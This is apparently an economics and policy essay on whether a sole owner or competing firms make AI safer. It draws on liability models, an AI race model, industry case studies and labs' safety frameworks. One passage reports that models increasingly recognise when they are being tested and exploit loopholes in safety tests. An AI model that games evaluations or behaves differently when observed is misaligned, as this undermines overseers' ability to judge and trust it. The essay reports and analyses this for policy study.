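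Insurance could help, but firms have little reason to buy enough of it. If the diagnostic firm insured itself for the full $100 million, four-fifths of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear. A government could make insurance compulsory. Under strict liability, a fair premium would be $3 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it, so spending $500,000 on the safeguard would save the firm $1 million. But this works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is working. If it cannot, the firm pays the same premium either way and has even less reason to be careful than without insurance. Shavell reached the same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004). An insurer can confirm fairly easily that a hospital has sprinklers, but judging how thoroughly a firm has tested an AI model is harder, especially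 if the firm keeps the model secret.

A government could instead require the firm to have a minimum amount of assets before it may sell the model. This would shut out some firms that could afford the average cost of their accidents but not the worst one, and in a concentrated market it could protect the incumbent from smaller rivals. Shavell also lists the option of extending liability to others who control the firm, such as a parent company. That could make a large difference in AI, where a small developer may have a very rich owner.

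A sole owner will usually have more assets than any one of several smaller firms would, but its failures can also be larger. For example, one firm might have $20 million and serve 100 hospitals, where ten smaller firms would each have $2 million and serve ten. If a fault affected all of a firm's customers and caused $1 million of harm at each hospital, either the large firm or a small one could pay only a fifth of the damages. If the fault affected only ten hospitals, the large firm could pay in full. The sole owner's size therefore makes liability more effective for local failures, but not for those that affect all its customers.

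### Safety along a supply chain

So far the owner has sold directly to hospitals. If it sells through ten vendors instead, both the owner and the vendors can pay for safety, and each may leave it to the other. Tsoy, whose model appeared in October 2026, works out what they would do. The moves come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on the model's safety.
2. Each vendor bargains with the provider over its access fee.
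3. Each vendor decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The vendors compete, each choosing how much to sell.

At every step the firms maximise their own profits, knowing what has already happened and anticipating what will follow. Only the vendors bear the cost of accidents. In a simple case of the model, a vendor's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + √*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples the provider collects for safety, *k* is the number the vendor adds, and *b* measures how expensive accidents are when there is little safety training. The vendor would pay the remaining cost, *a*, even with a perfectly trained model. The square root reflects the assumption that the provider's general data is less useful for a particular task than the vendor's own. For instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples do as much good as 100 of the vendor's.

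Each vendor has a target for total safety and makes up the difference between that target and what the provider supplies. If the target is 300 and the provider supplies 10,000 examples, worth 100, the vendor adds 200. If the provider supplies 40,000, worth 200, the vendor adds 100. The product is equally safe in both cases, so the provider's extra work only saves the vendor money. More work by the provider makes the product safer only once it has collected more than 90,000 examples.

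The provider may still spend less than the vendors would collectively like. Suppose $700,000 of safety training would save each of the ten vendors $100,000, or $1 million in all. The provider would have to spend the money before bargaining over fees. If it has as much bargaining power as each vendor and charges a flat subscription, it can recover about half the savings, or $500,000, so it does not do the training. The vendors would gain by jointly paying for it, but each bargains separately. Tsoy finds that the provider spends even less when it charges by the amount of text processed than when it charges a subscription.

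Competition has the opposite effect on the vendors. A vendor that reduces its accident costs can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the vendor but mostly a transfer within the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that with ten vendors whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), a vendor gains four times as much from reducing its accident costs as the industry does. In the simple case above, it aims for twice as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profits.

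Adding vendors does not always make products safer, because each vendor then has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. On the same assumptions, each vendor aims for about a third less safety when there are ten vendors than when there are two. But the provider spends more as the number of vendors grows, because more customers pay for the same work. With enough vendors, the provider's spending can exceed the vendors' targets, and the vendors then stop adding any of their own. Total safety can therefore fall at first as vendors enter the market, and then rise.

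Tsoy also considers several upstream providers, and finds that fees fall but spending on safety stays the same. A rival offer lets a vendor bargain for a lower fee, but it does not change how much more the vendor will pay for a safer model. If that is right, breaking up the upstream monopoly would save vendors money without making patients safer. The result comes from a short extension that assumes switching is difficult and leaves out rivalry over who releases first, which the next section covers.

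Minimum standards never reduce total safety in this model, but they may not increase it either. A standard for the vendors' finished products has no effect if it is below the target they already aim for. Above that level, it makes the products safer, and the provider spends at least as much as before. A standard for the provider's model can fail because vendors may respond by doing less safety work themselves. If a regulator makes the provider go from 10,000 examples to 40,000, the vendors in the example above cut their own work from 200 to 100, and patients are no safer. An assessor who tested only the provider's model would see an improvement that never reached the hospitals. Very strict standards can also make vendors stop using the provider's model or drive the provider out of the market. These results assume perfect enforcement. Tsoy notes that an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues,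 with one provider and one downstream firm, found that weak rules could make safety worse.

Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase spending on safety. If the law only moves part of the vendors' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and everyone spends the same on safety as before. Liability beyond what the vendors already bear does increase spending if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it cannot, the extra cost mainly reduces sales, which leaves less money for safety. The effect of the EU directive therefore depends more on whether it lets patients recover losses that nobody pays for today than on whether they recover them from the vendor or the provider.

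The model can assume that firms are always able to pay for their accidents because it excludes catastrophic risk. If one fault caused missed tumours at all 100 hospitals, the damages could exceed the combined assets of the vendors and the owner. Shavell's analysis is the better guide in that case, and it predicts that they would spend too little on preventing such a failure, even if their incentives worked well for smaller ones.

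## Comparing one owner with several rivals

In Tsoy's model, several providers would spend as much on safety as one, but the model leaves out any race to release first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled only such a race, and found that more competitors usually make a disaster more likely. Findings from real industries are mixed. Competition made vehicle inspectors in New York more lenient, but heart-attack patients in England became more likely to survive where hospitals competed.

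### A race to release first

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

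μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which is how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

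Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They start with the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so replacing a loss with a win is worth the difference, *se*. The team gains ε*se*/μ.
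- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now less safe by ε. The team loses ε/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ / (*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, cutting corners never pays and every team chooses complete safety.

With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, which raises the risk to 80%. An extra rival reduces what a team loses by cutting corners, because a team that will probably be beaten is unlikely to be the one whose AI fails. The gain from cutting corners stays the same, since ε*se*/μ does not depend on the number of teams.

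Reducing enmity lowers the risk, but by less when more teams compete. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 50% to zero with two teams, but only from 80% to 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing to take more care than the equilibrium would produce. Such an agreement would have to comply with competition law.

### What the teams know about each other

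The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability, a weak team knows that it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team would have to lower its own level to 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth 0.2. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the second team would try to overtake it. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

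The equations of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 12.0% | 26.5% |

In one case, five teams are safer than two. It occurs when each team knows only its own capability, capability matters a lot and enmity is moderate. A team then takes risks only if its capability is below a cut-off of *en* − *e* + 1, and the further below it is, the more risk it takes. When μ is above the cut-off, the risk of disaster is

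((*en* − *e* + 1) / μ)ⁿ × 1/(*n* + 1)

If every team is below the cut-off, even the winner takes some risk. The overall risk is the chance of this happening multiplied by the average size of the winner's risk when it does. With two teams, the cut-off is 1.5 and the overall risk is 14% × 1/3, or about 4.7%. With five teams, the cut-off is 3 and the overall risk is 24% × 1/6, or about 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. In this example, the winner of a five-team race is more likely to take some risk, because the extra competition raises the cut-off. But the best of five teams is usually not far below the cut-off, so it takes only a small risk. Adding teams soon stops reducing the risk, which, with the same *e* and μ, is about 3% for three or four teams, 12.5% for seven and 34% for ten.

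AI developers are probably closest to the case where everyone's capability is public, because leaderboards and shared tests show how good each company's released models are, though they show less about unreleased ones. In the public case, adding teams always increases the danger. A small lead is also dangerous, and the leading models of late 2026 are close in capability.

In the model, a lone team chooses complete safety because it has no rival to overtake and so gains nothing by cutting corners. This result follows from the assumption that precautions only slow a team down, so it doesn't show that a single owner is safest in practice. Real safety work also costs money, and a sole owner may refuse to pay for it, even without rivals, when much of the harm would fall on patients.

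The model also leaves out customers, who might pay for a safer product, and regulators, who might forbid a dangerous one. It describes a single race with a very large prize for finishing first. Companies that sell to hospitals instead compete repeatedly, as contracts come up for renewal every few years. Other industries are a better guide to how that kind of competition affects safety.

### Garages

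Vehicle inspection is the clearest example of competition weakening enforcement. New York State requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state also fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price but can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

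*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. For each garage, it counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. One more rival raised the chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or by about 0.09 after adjusting for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Because only 7% of cars fail, even the smaller figure means that an extra rival lets through about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Each further rival had a smaller effect than the one before, up to about the sixth.

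Drivers in crowded neighbourhoods might look after their cars better. To check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 garages that test only their owners' fleets, such as police cars. Those garages have no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. At ordinary garages, competition had the largest effect on cars whose results are easiest to manipulate, which suggests cheating. It had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition.

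A false pass lets the driver keep an old car on the road and the garage keep a customer, while other people breathe the exhaust. Bennett and colleagues also mention a study by Becker and Milbourn, in which credit ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. The bond issuers paid for the ratings, so they too wanted a lenient inspector. AI developers would be in the same position if they could choose which private firms tested their models for safety.

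### Hospitals

Patients want to survive, so one might expect hospitals to compete by giving better care. Kessler and McClellan (1999), in *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?*, tested this with data on nearly all elderly Americans outside rural areas who went to hospital with a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994. The patients were covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

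A good hospital attracts patients from a wide area, which can make it look as if it has more rivals than it does. To measure competition, Kessler and McClellan therefore used the distance to each hospital and basic facts about the patients and hospitals to predict where patients would go. They calculated the concentration index from those predictions, then compared changes over time within the same postal areas.

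In the 1990s, patients in the least competitive quarter of areas were 1.46 percentage points more likely to die within a year than patients in the most competitive quarter. This difference equals 4.4% of the average death rate in 1994. Treatment also cost about 8% more in the least competitive quarter. The average concentration index was 6,350 there and 1,770 in the most competitive quarter. The lower figure is just below the level that US agencies now call highly concentrated.

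The results for the 1980s were less clear. Competition made treatment more expensive and may have saved some lives, but most of the differences in health were too small to be sure of. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the growth of managed care, in which insurers bargain with hospitals over prices and treatment. In states where such insurers had many members, patients in competitive areas had cheaper treatment and lower death rates. These insurers deal with many hospitals, so they can probably judge them better than a patient with chest pains can.

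England tried competition among hospitals twice, with opposite results. In 1991 the government introduced an internal market in the National Health Service, promoted competition until 1995, and then gradually turned against it. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes to study deaths from heart attacks, measuring competition by the hospitals within a 30-minute drive. They found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths from heart attacks. Hospitals competed mainly on price, and buyers could easily see prices and waiting times but had little information about the quality of care. Hospitals seem to have improved prices and waiting times at the expense of care that nobody was measuring.

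The second attempt, in 2006, changed both conditions. The Health Service told family doctors to offer patients at least five hospitals, and set up a website with information about the hospitals. It also paid hospitals a set amount for each diagnosis, so a hospital could not win patients by being cheaper. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) describes a 2013 study of these reforms by Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper. They compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to those with few, since the reforms gave patients in remote areas little real choice. Patients began to move towards hospitals with shorter waits, fewer infections and better survival rates. After the reforms, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. Spending did not rise noticeably.

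Ambulances usually take heart-attack patients to the nearest hospital, so most of the patients whose survival improved had not chosen where to go. Hospitals seem to have improved care overall to attract the patients who could choose. The American Economic Association also cites a 2015 study that found that English hospitals facing more competition were better managed. Similarly, if a few demanding hospitals can switch to another supplier's diagnostic model, the improvements a supplier makes to keep them may also protect patients at hospitals that cannot switch.

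### Nuclear power stations

Electricity customers cannot see how safely a reactor runs, and most never ask. Around 2000, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition. Utilities, which had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers worried that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

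Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Each estimate was imprecise because such events are rare. The sold reactors also generated more electricity than before.

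Hausman thinks profits explain both changes. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner selling power at market prices loses a lot of money each day it stands idle. An unsafe plant is likely to break down or be shut by the regulator. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown. Hausman warns that the result depends on a strict regulator with the power to close a plant. The result might also not hold for a plant that is about to close for good, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

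The improvement may be smaller than it first seemed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they regarded as problems in the data and methods used to study unplanned reactor shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a comment the same year. They disagree about whether safety improved, so the fear that it would collapse looks mistaken either way. None of this work measures the risk of a rare catastrophe, which is what worries people most about nuclear power. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents also have a lower risk of a large one.

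### What customers want and what they can see

The studies disagree less once we look at what firms had to do to win business.

| Case | How firms won business | Could customers judge safety? | Effect of competition on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages, 2007–2010 | By passing cars | Yes, but they wanted leniency | Worse |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Mainly by low prices | Hardly | Worse |
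| English hospitals after 2006 | By better care and shorter waits | Partly | Better |
| US hospitals, 1991 and 1994 | By care and price, often through insurers | Partly | Better |
| US reactors after their sale | By selling power at market prices | No, but a regulator could close a plant | Better, or little change |

Competition pushes firms towards whatever their customers reward. This improves safety if customers want it and can recognise it. Otherwise, someone else has to make danger expensive for firms, as the nuclear regulator did. Fixed prices strengthen the effect of competition because they leave firms with only quality to compete on. They helped English patients after 2006, but they also gave New York garages a reason to compete by being lenient. Fixed prices weaken a sole owner's incentive to improve its product, because it earns nothing extra from doing so.

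The tumour example resembles the hospital cases. The 100 hospitals want accurate diagnoses, but they cannot easily see how often a model misses a tumour, because a missed tumour may not be discovered for years. If several suppliers competed before anybody published reliable miss rates, they would probably compete on price, speed and ease of use, as English hospitals did in the 1990s. An assessor who wants competition to improve safety should therefore arrange for independent measurement first. With only one supplier, publishing the miss rate would still help doctors decide how far to trust the model, but the hospitals would have no other supplier to switch to.

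The case of misuse is more like that of the garages. Suppose a company sells a model to biology laboratories and screens their requests for anything that could help somebody make a weapon. Honest customers dislike the screening when it blocks legitimate work, dishonest customers want it gone, and the possible victims are not customers. A rival with weaker screening would win business from both groups of customers, and the first company would be under pressure to weaken its own. A sole owner could keep strict screening without losing customers to a rival, although it might still decide that the screening cost too much.

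The nuclear example suggests that a regulator's threat to suspend an unsafe diagnostic model is more believable when there are five suppliers than when there is one. The threat would give any supplier a reason to avoid faults, because the supplier would lose money for as long as its model was suspended. A regulator that suspended one of five models could move the affected hospitals to the others, provided that the hospitals were ready to switch. Suspending a sole owner's model would leave all 100 hospitals without one, and the owner would know how reluctant the regulator was to do that.

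None of these studies compares a single unregulated owner with several unregulated rivals. Even the least competitive US hospitals had some distant competitors, and the utilities that sold their reactors had operated under price regulation. The studies are better evidence about whether competition improves or worsens safety than about how dangerous a complete monopoly would be.

### How AI companies respond to each other

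We can't yet make as good a comparison in AI as the one between hospitals, because no company has had a monopoly on the most capable models. We can only see how companies behave, and what they promise, while they compete.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Most of these efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. Several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Competition was intense at the time, but it had evidently not eliminated safeguards, which is the outcome the race model predicts when capability hardly matters.

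Bengio and colleagues also report that safety testing before release has become less reliable. Models more often recognise that they are being tested, and they find loopholes in the tests. This makes it harder for customers and regulators to judge how safe a model is, so competition is less likely to reward safety.

Some companies have written their rivals into their frameworks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the version of April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would first do the following:

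- confirm that the risks in the world really had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

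A sensible argument for such a clause is that one careful company may prevent little harm by holding back a dangerous system if a similar one is already available to everyone. But the company itself judges whether the conditions hold, and has a commercial reason to decide that they do. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because if every other company only had to stay slightly safer than the least careful one, that company would in effect set the standard for the whole industry. The check on overall risk is the main protection against this and the hardest for an outsider to verify.

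In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its models became too capable for its safety measures. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

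GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the other changes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Some of the old commitments, including a demanding level of security against theft, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, and it promised to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost. GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was nevertheless rather negative. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

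These documents are direct evidence that developers consider their rivals when deciding how careful to be. They are weaker evidence that competition has made any model less safe, because a company that wanted to spend less on safety for its own reasons could also blame its competitors, and promises about future models are poor evidence of the safeguards on today's. The policies' reasoning is close to that in the race model, where each team would accept more safety if it knew the others would too.

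OpenAI's clause could lower its safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's could raise them when a rival finds something better. A sole owner of the diagnostic model could make both promises, but neither would ever take effect because it would have no rivals. It could not use a rival's carelessness as an excuse to relax its safeguards, or learn a better way to catch missed tumours from a more careful rival.

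## Finding out who writes the safety standard

A sole owner may have no rivals to learn from, but it may still have to meet a safety standard. An assessor should find out who wrote it, because an owner can shape a standard through its patents, the drafting committee, or its existing practices.

Suppose a regulator decides that every diagnostic model must double-check ambiguous scans. If a patent covers the only practical way of doing this, competitors need the patent owner's permission to obey the law. If a standards body drafts the requirement, many of the experts on its committee may work for the owner, because few other people know the subject well. If nobody writes a standard, a sole supplier's practice is likely to become the de facto standard, and a court may use it to decide whether that supplier was careful.

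AI safety standards are still too new to show how such conflicts end. The record for table saws is much longer, because one company spent more than 20 years trying to make its patented safety device compulsory.

### The table saw that stops

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, worked out how to stop the blade when it touches a finger. *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (Adler, 2017) describes the mechanism. The saw applies a small voltage to the blade, and contact with skin changes the current. That change triggers a brake that jams a piece of aluminium into the blade and stops it in less than five milliseconds, so the user gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

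Gass spent several years trying to license the brake to the big manufacturers. In 2002 he came close to a deal with Ryobi. The royalty would have been 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 8% if most of the industry also bought licences, but he gave up after months of negotiation over the contract. Other manufacturers wanted him to cover the cost of any lawsuit if the brake failed. He refused, because he would not be making the saws. In November 2004 he and his colleagues began selling their own saws under the name SawStop.

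In April 2003, they had already asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that regulates household products, to require this level of protection on every table saw. In 2011, the Commission voted unanimously to start work on a rule. It proposed one in 2017 and published a revised version in November 2023. The rule would have required that a saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that stands in for a finger and moves towards the blade at one metre per second.

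CPSC's revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), estimates that table-saw blades cause about 49,000 injuries a year that need medical treatment, and that these injuries cost society $3.97 billion, more than two-thirds of it for pain and suffering. Amputations make up 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost. The industry's voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010, but users have to remove them for some cuts. Hospital emergency departments treated about 30,000 of these injuries in 2021, about the same as in 2010.

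The Commission estimated the rule's net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. These totals appear to leave out its own assumption that the brake would prevent only 90% of the harm. With that assumption included, the net benefit is about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, which is still very large. But the cheapest saws would have more than doubled in price, to $400 or more, and total sales could have fallen by 17% to 50%.

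The cost estimates do not include royalties. Economists treat a royalty as a transfer, because the patent owner gains what the manufacturer pays. A rule can therefore pass a cost-benefit test while giving one firm the power to charge all its competitors, so an assessor has to look at that power separately.

### A second method that worked

The Commission wrote its proposal as a performance standard, which sets the result a product must achieve and lets manufacturers choose the method. This is the usual way to stop a safety rule from favouring one firm's technology, and at first it seemed to work. Bosch developed a saw that used an explosive charge to drop the blade below the table, and both it and SawStop's saw would have passed easily. In the Commission's tests, Bosch's saw cut between 1.8 and 2.5 millimetres into the probe, and SawStop's cut between 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres.

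SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and in January 2017 barred it from importing or selling the saw. By then Bosch had a different way to meet the proposed standard, but no legal right to use it in the United States.

Patents can have this effect because some of them claim more than one mechanism. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that some patents appear to cover any system that reacts quickly enough after detecting contact. If a patent does claim the result that a performance standard requires, being free to choose a method does little to help competitors. The Institute is the trade group of SawStop's competitors, so it had an interest in reading the patents broadly.

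The Commission hoped that manufacturers would invent more alternatives during the three years before the rule took effect. Its main example was a system from the Felder Group, which senses a hand approaching and uses electromagnets to pull the blade down before contact. Felder offered it only on a saw that cost more than $25,000. The Commission had no authority to license anyone's patents or control prices, so it could not have helped if the owner refused a licence. (A later section covers compulsory licences and patent pledges.)

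In February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to give one patent, number 9,724,840, to the public on the day a rule took effect. Its chief executive said opponents had identified this patent as their main obstacle. But SawStop had more than 100 patents, and in May 2024 it sued Felder for infringing three of the others.

The Commission announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the proposal, and formally withdrew it on 29 September. The announcement, CPSC (2025), also covers several unrelated rules, including one on off-road vehicles. It gives the general reasons that the rules did not match the agency's priorities and failed to advance safety, and that some had waited years for final action. Acting chairman Peter Feldman added that the agency would not pursue rules that imposed unnecessary costs, reduced competition or gave foreign competitors an unfair advantage. He did not name SawStop, but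 a German company had owned it since 2017. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives only one reason, that the Commission no longer intended to issue final rules.

### Who blocked the saw standard?

Feldman blamed the patent owner. He cast the only dissenting vote when the Commission voted 3–1 to publish the revised proposal. In a statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), he warned that the Commission risked creating a monopoly because it didn't know the status of most of the patents or whether SawStop would license them. After the Felder lawsuit, Feldman and Dziak called SawStop a gatekeeper in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024). They recalled that its chief executive had denied this at a hearing and had called the topic of licensing "moot". Stuart's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (2024)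 reports that competitors had also told the Commission that SawStop refused them licences.

Another commissioner, Richard Trumka, blamed the other manufacturers. He suggested they were afraid that if they sold a safer saw, customers injured on their ordinary saws would sue. He also pointed out that Bosch, Hitachi and two other large companies had worked together on their own safety technology, and might already have the right to use it. Adler, who was a commissioner in 2017, emphasised the votes at Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the body that publishes the voluntary standard. UL spent almost five years developing a performance test for systems like SawStop's. The requirement failed votes in 2015 and 2016, and Adler writes that industry participants overwhelmingly opposed it.

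The fear of lawsuits was reasonable. Carlos Osorio injured his hand on a Ryobi saw and sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have used Gass's invention. Gass testified for him as an expert. A jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the award in 2011. No law required the brake, but one company's use of it had begun to influence what a court expected of other manufacturers.

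These explanations fit different periods. The manufacturers' resistance better explains the early years, when Gass was offering licences and few companies wanted them. It also explains the failed votes at UL, which came before the import ban on Bosch. Patents became a more serious obstacle after the ban, because by then at least one large competitor had built a working saw. But some of the patents were running out. One that the Power Tool Institute cited as an obstacle expires in 2026, before a rule published in 2024 would have taken effect.

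The case also shows that a safety rule can increase concentration even if the patent owner behaves well. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small businesses within the US government, expected the cost of complying to drive most or all small manufacturers out of the market. The Commission counted seven small firms among the 23 suppliers. It accepted that some would probably leave and that the rest might have to pay royalties to a competitor.

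For the diagnostic model, the best time to settle the licence terms for a patented safeguard is before the safeguard becomes compulsory. Hospitals and competitors can still refuse the licence then, so the patent owner has a reason to offer reasonable terms. Once every model must include the safeguard, the owner can ask for much more.

### Packing the meeting

A company without a useful patent can try to win the vote on a standard. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how steel companies did this to keep out a competitor's plastic product. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the Code as law, and many insurers refuse to cover buildings that do not follow it. In 1980 the Code approved only steel for most conduit, the tubing that carries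 electrical wires through a building. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the Association to approve plastic too.

One of the Association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the Association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the country's largest steel-conduit producer, recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. None of the recruits spoke to explain their opposition, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

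Indian Head appealed to the Association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got round the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied had broken none of the Association's rules, and found that it had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. The belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a tall building. But the jury concluded that Allied had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law triples.

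Allied claimed immunity under US competition law, which protects companies that lobby the government, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. It argued that influencing the Code was a way of influencing the governments that adopted it. The Supreme Court rejected this by seven votes to two, because the Association was a private body with no official authority from any government, and its voters included companies with a financial interest in the result. The Court decided only that Allied could not claim immunity, not whether its conduct broke the antitrust laws. The damages covered sales that Indian Head lost because of the Code's own influence on the market, not those it lost because governments had turned the Code into law.

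The same campaign can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on where it takes place. The owner of the diagnostic model would normally be immune if it lobbied a legislature to write its preferred test into law, but its competitors could sue if it packed a private standards body's committee to get the same test. An excluded competitor might still wait years for a remedy. The Supreme Court ruled only after the Association had approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 Code and for all buildings in 1987.

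### Answering one's own question

Safety standards have to be interpreted as well as written. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) describes how two committee members misused their power to interpret one. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, since a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller was the leading manufacturer of these devices. In 1971 a newcomer called Hydrolevel won one of McDonnell & Miller's major customers with a device that waited briefly before cutting the fuel, so that bubbles and surges would not trigger it.

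John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. ASME did not know about Hardin's role and passed him the letter to answer. ASME's procedures let a chairman send an unofficial reply without consulting the full subcommittee. Hardin wrote that such devices gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level, and ASME sent his reply on its letterhead.

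McDonnell & Miller then showed the reply to customers as evidence that Hydrolevel's device broke the code. Hydrolevel found out months later and obtained a correction, which explained that a delay was acceptable as long as the fuel stopped in time. Many customers still believed the original letter. Hydrolevel sued after James revealed his part in the affair at a Senate hearing, but went bankrupt before the trial.

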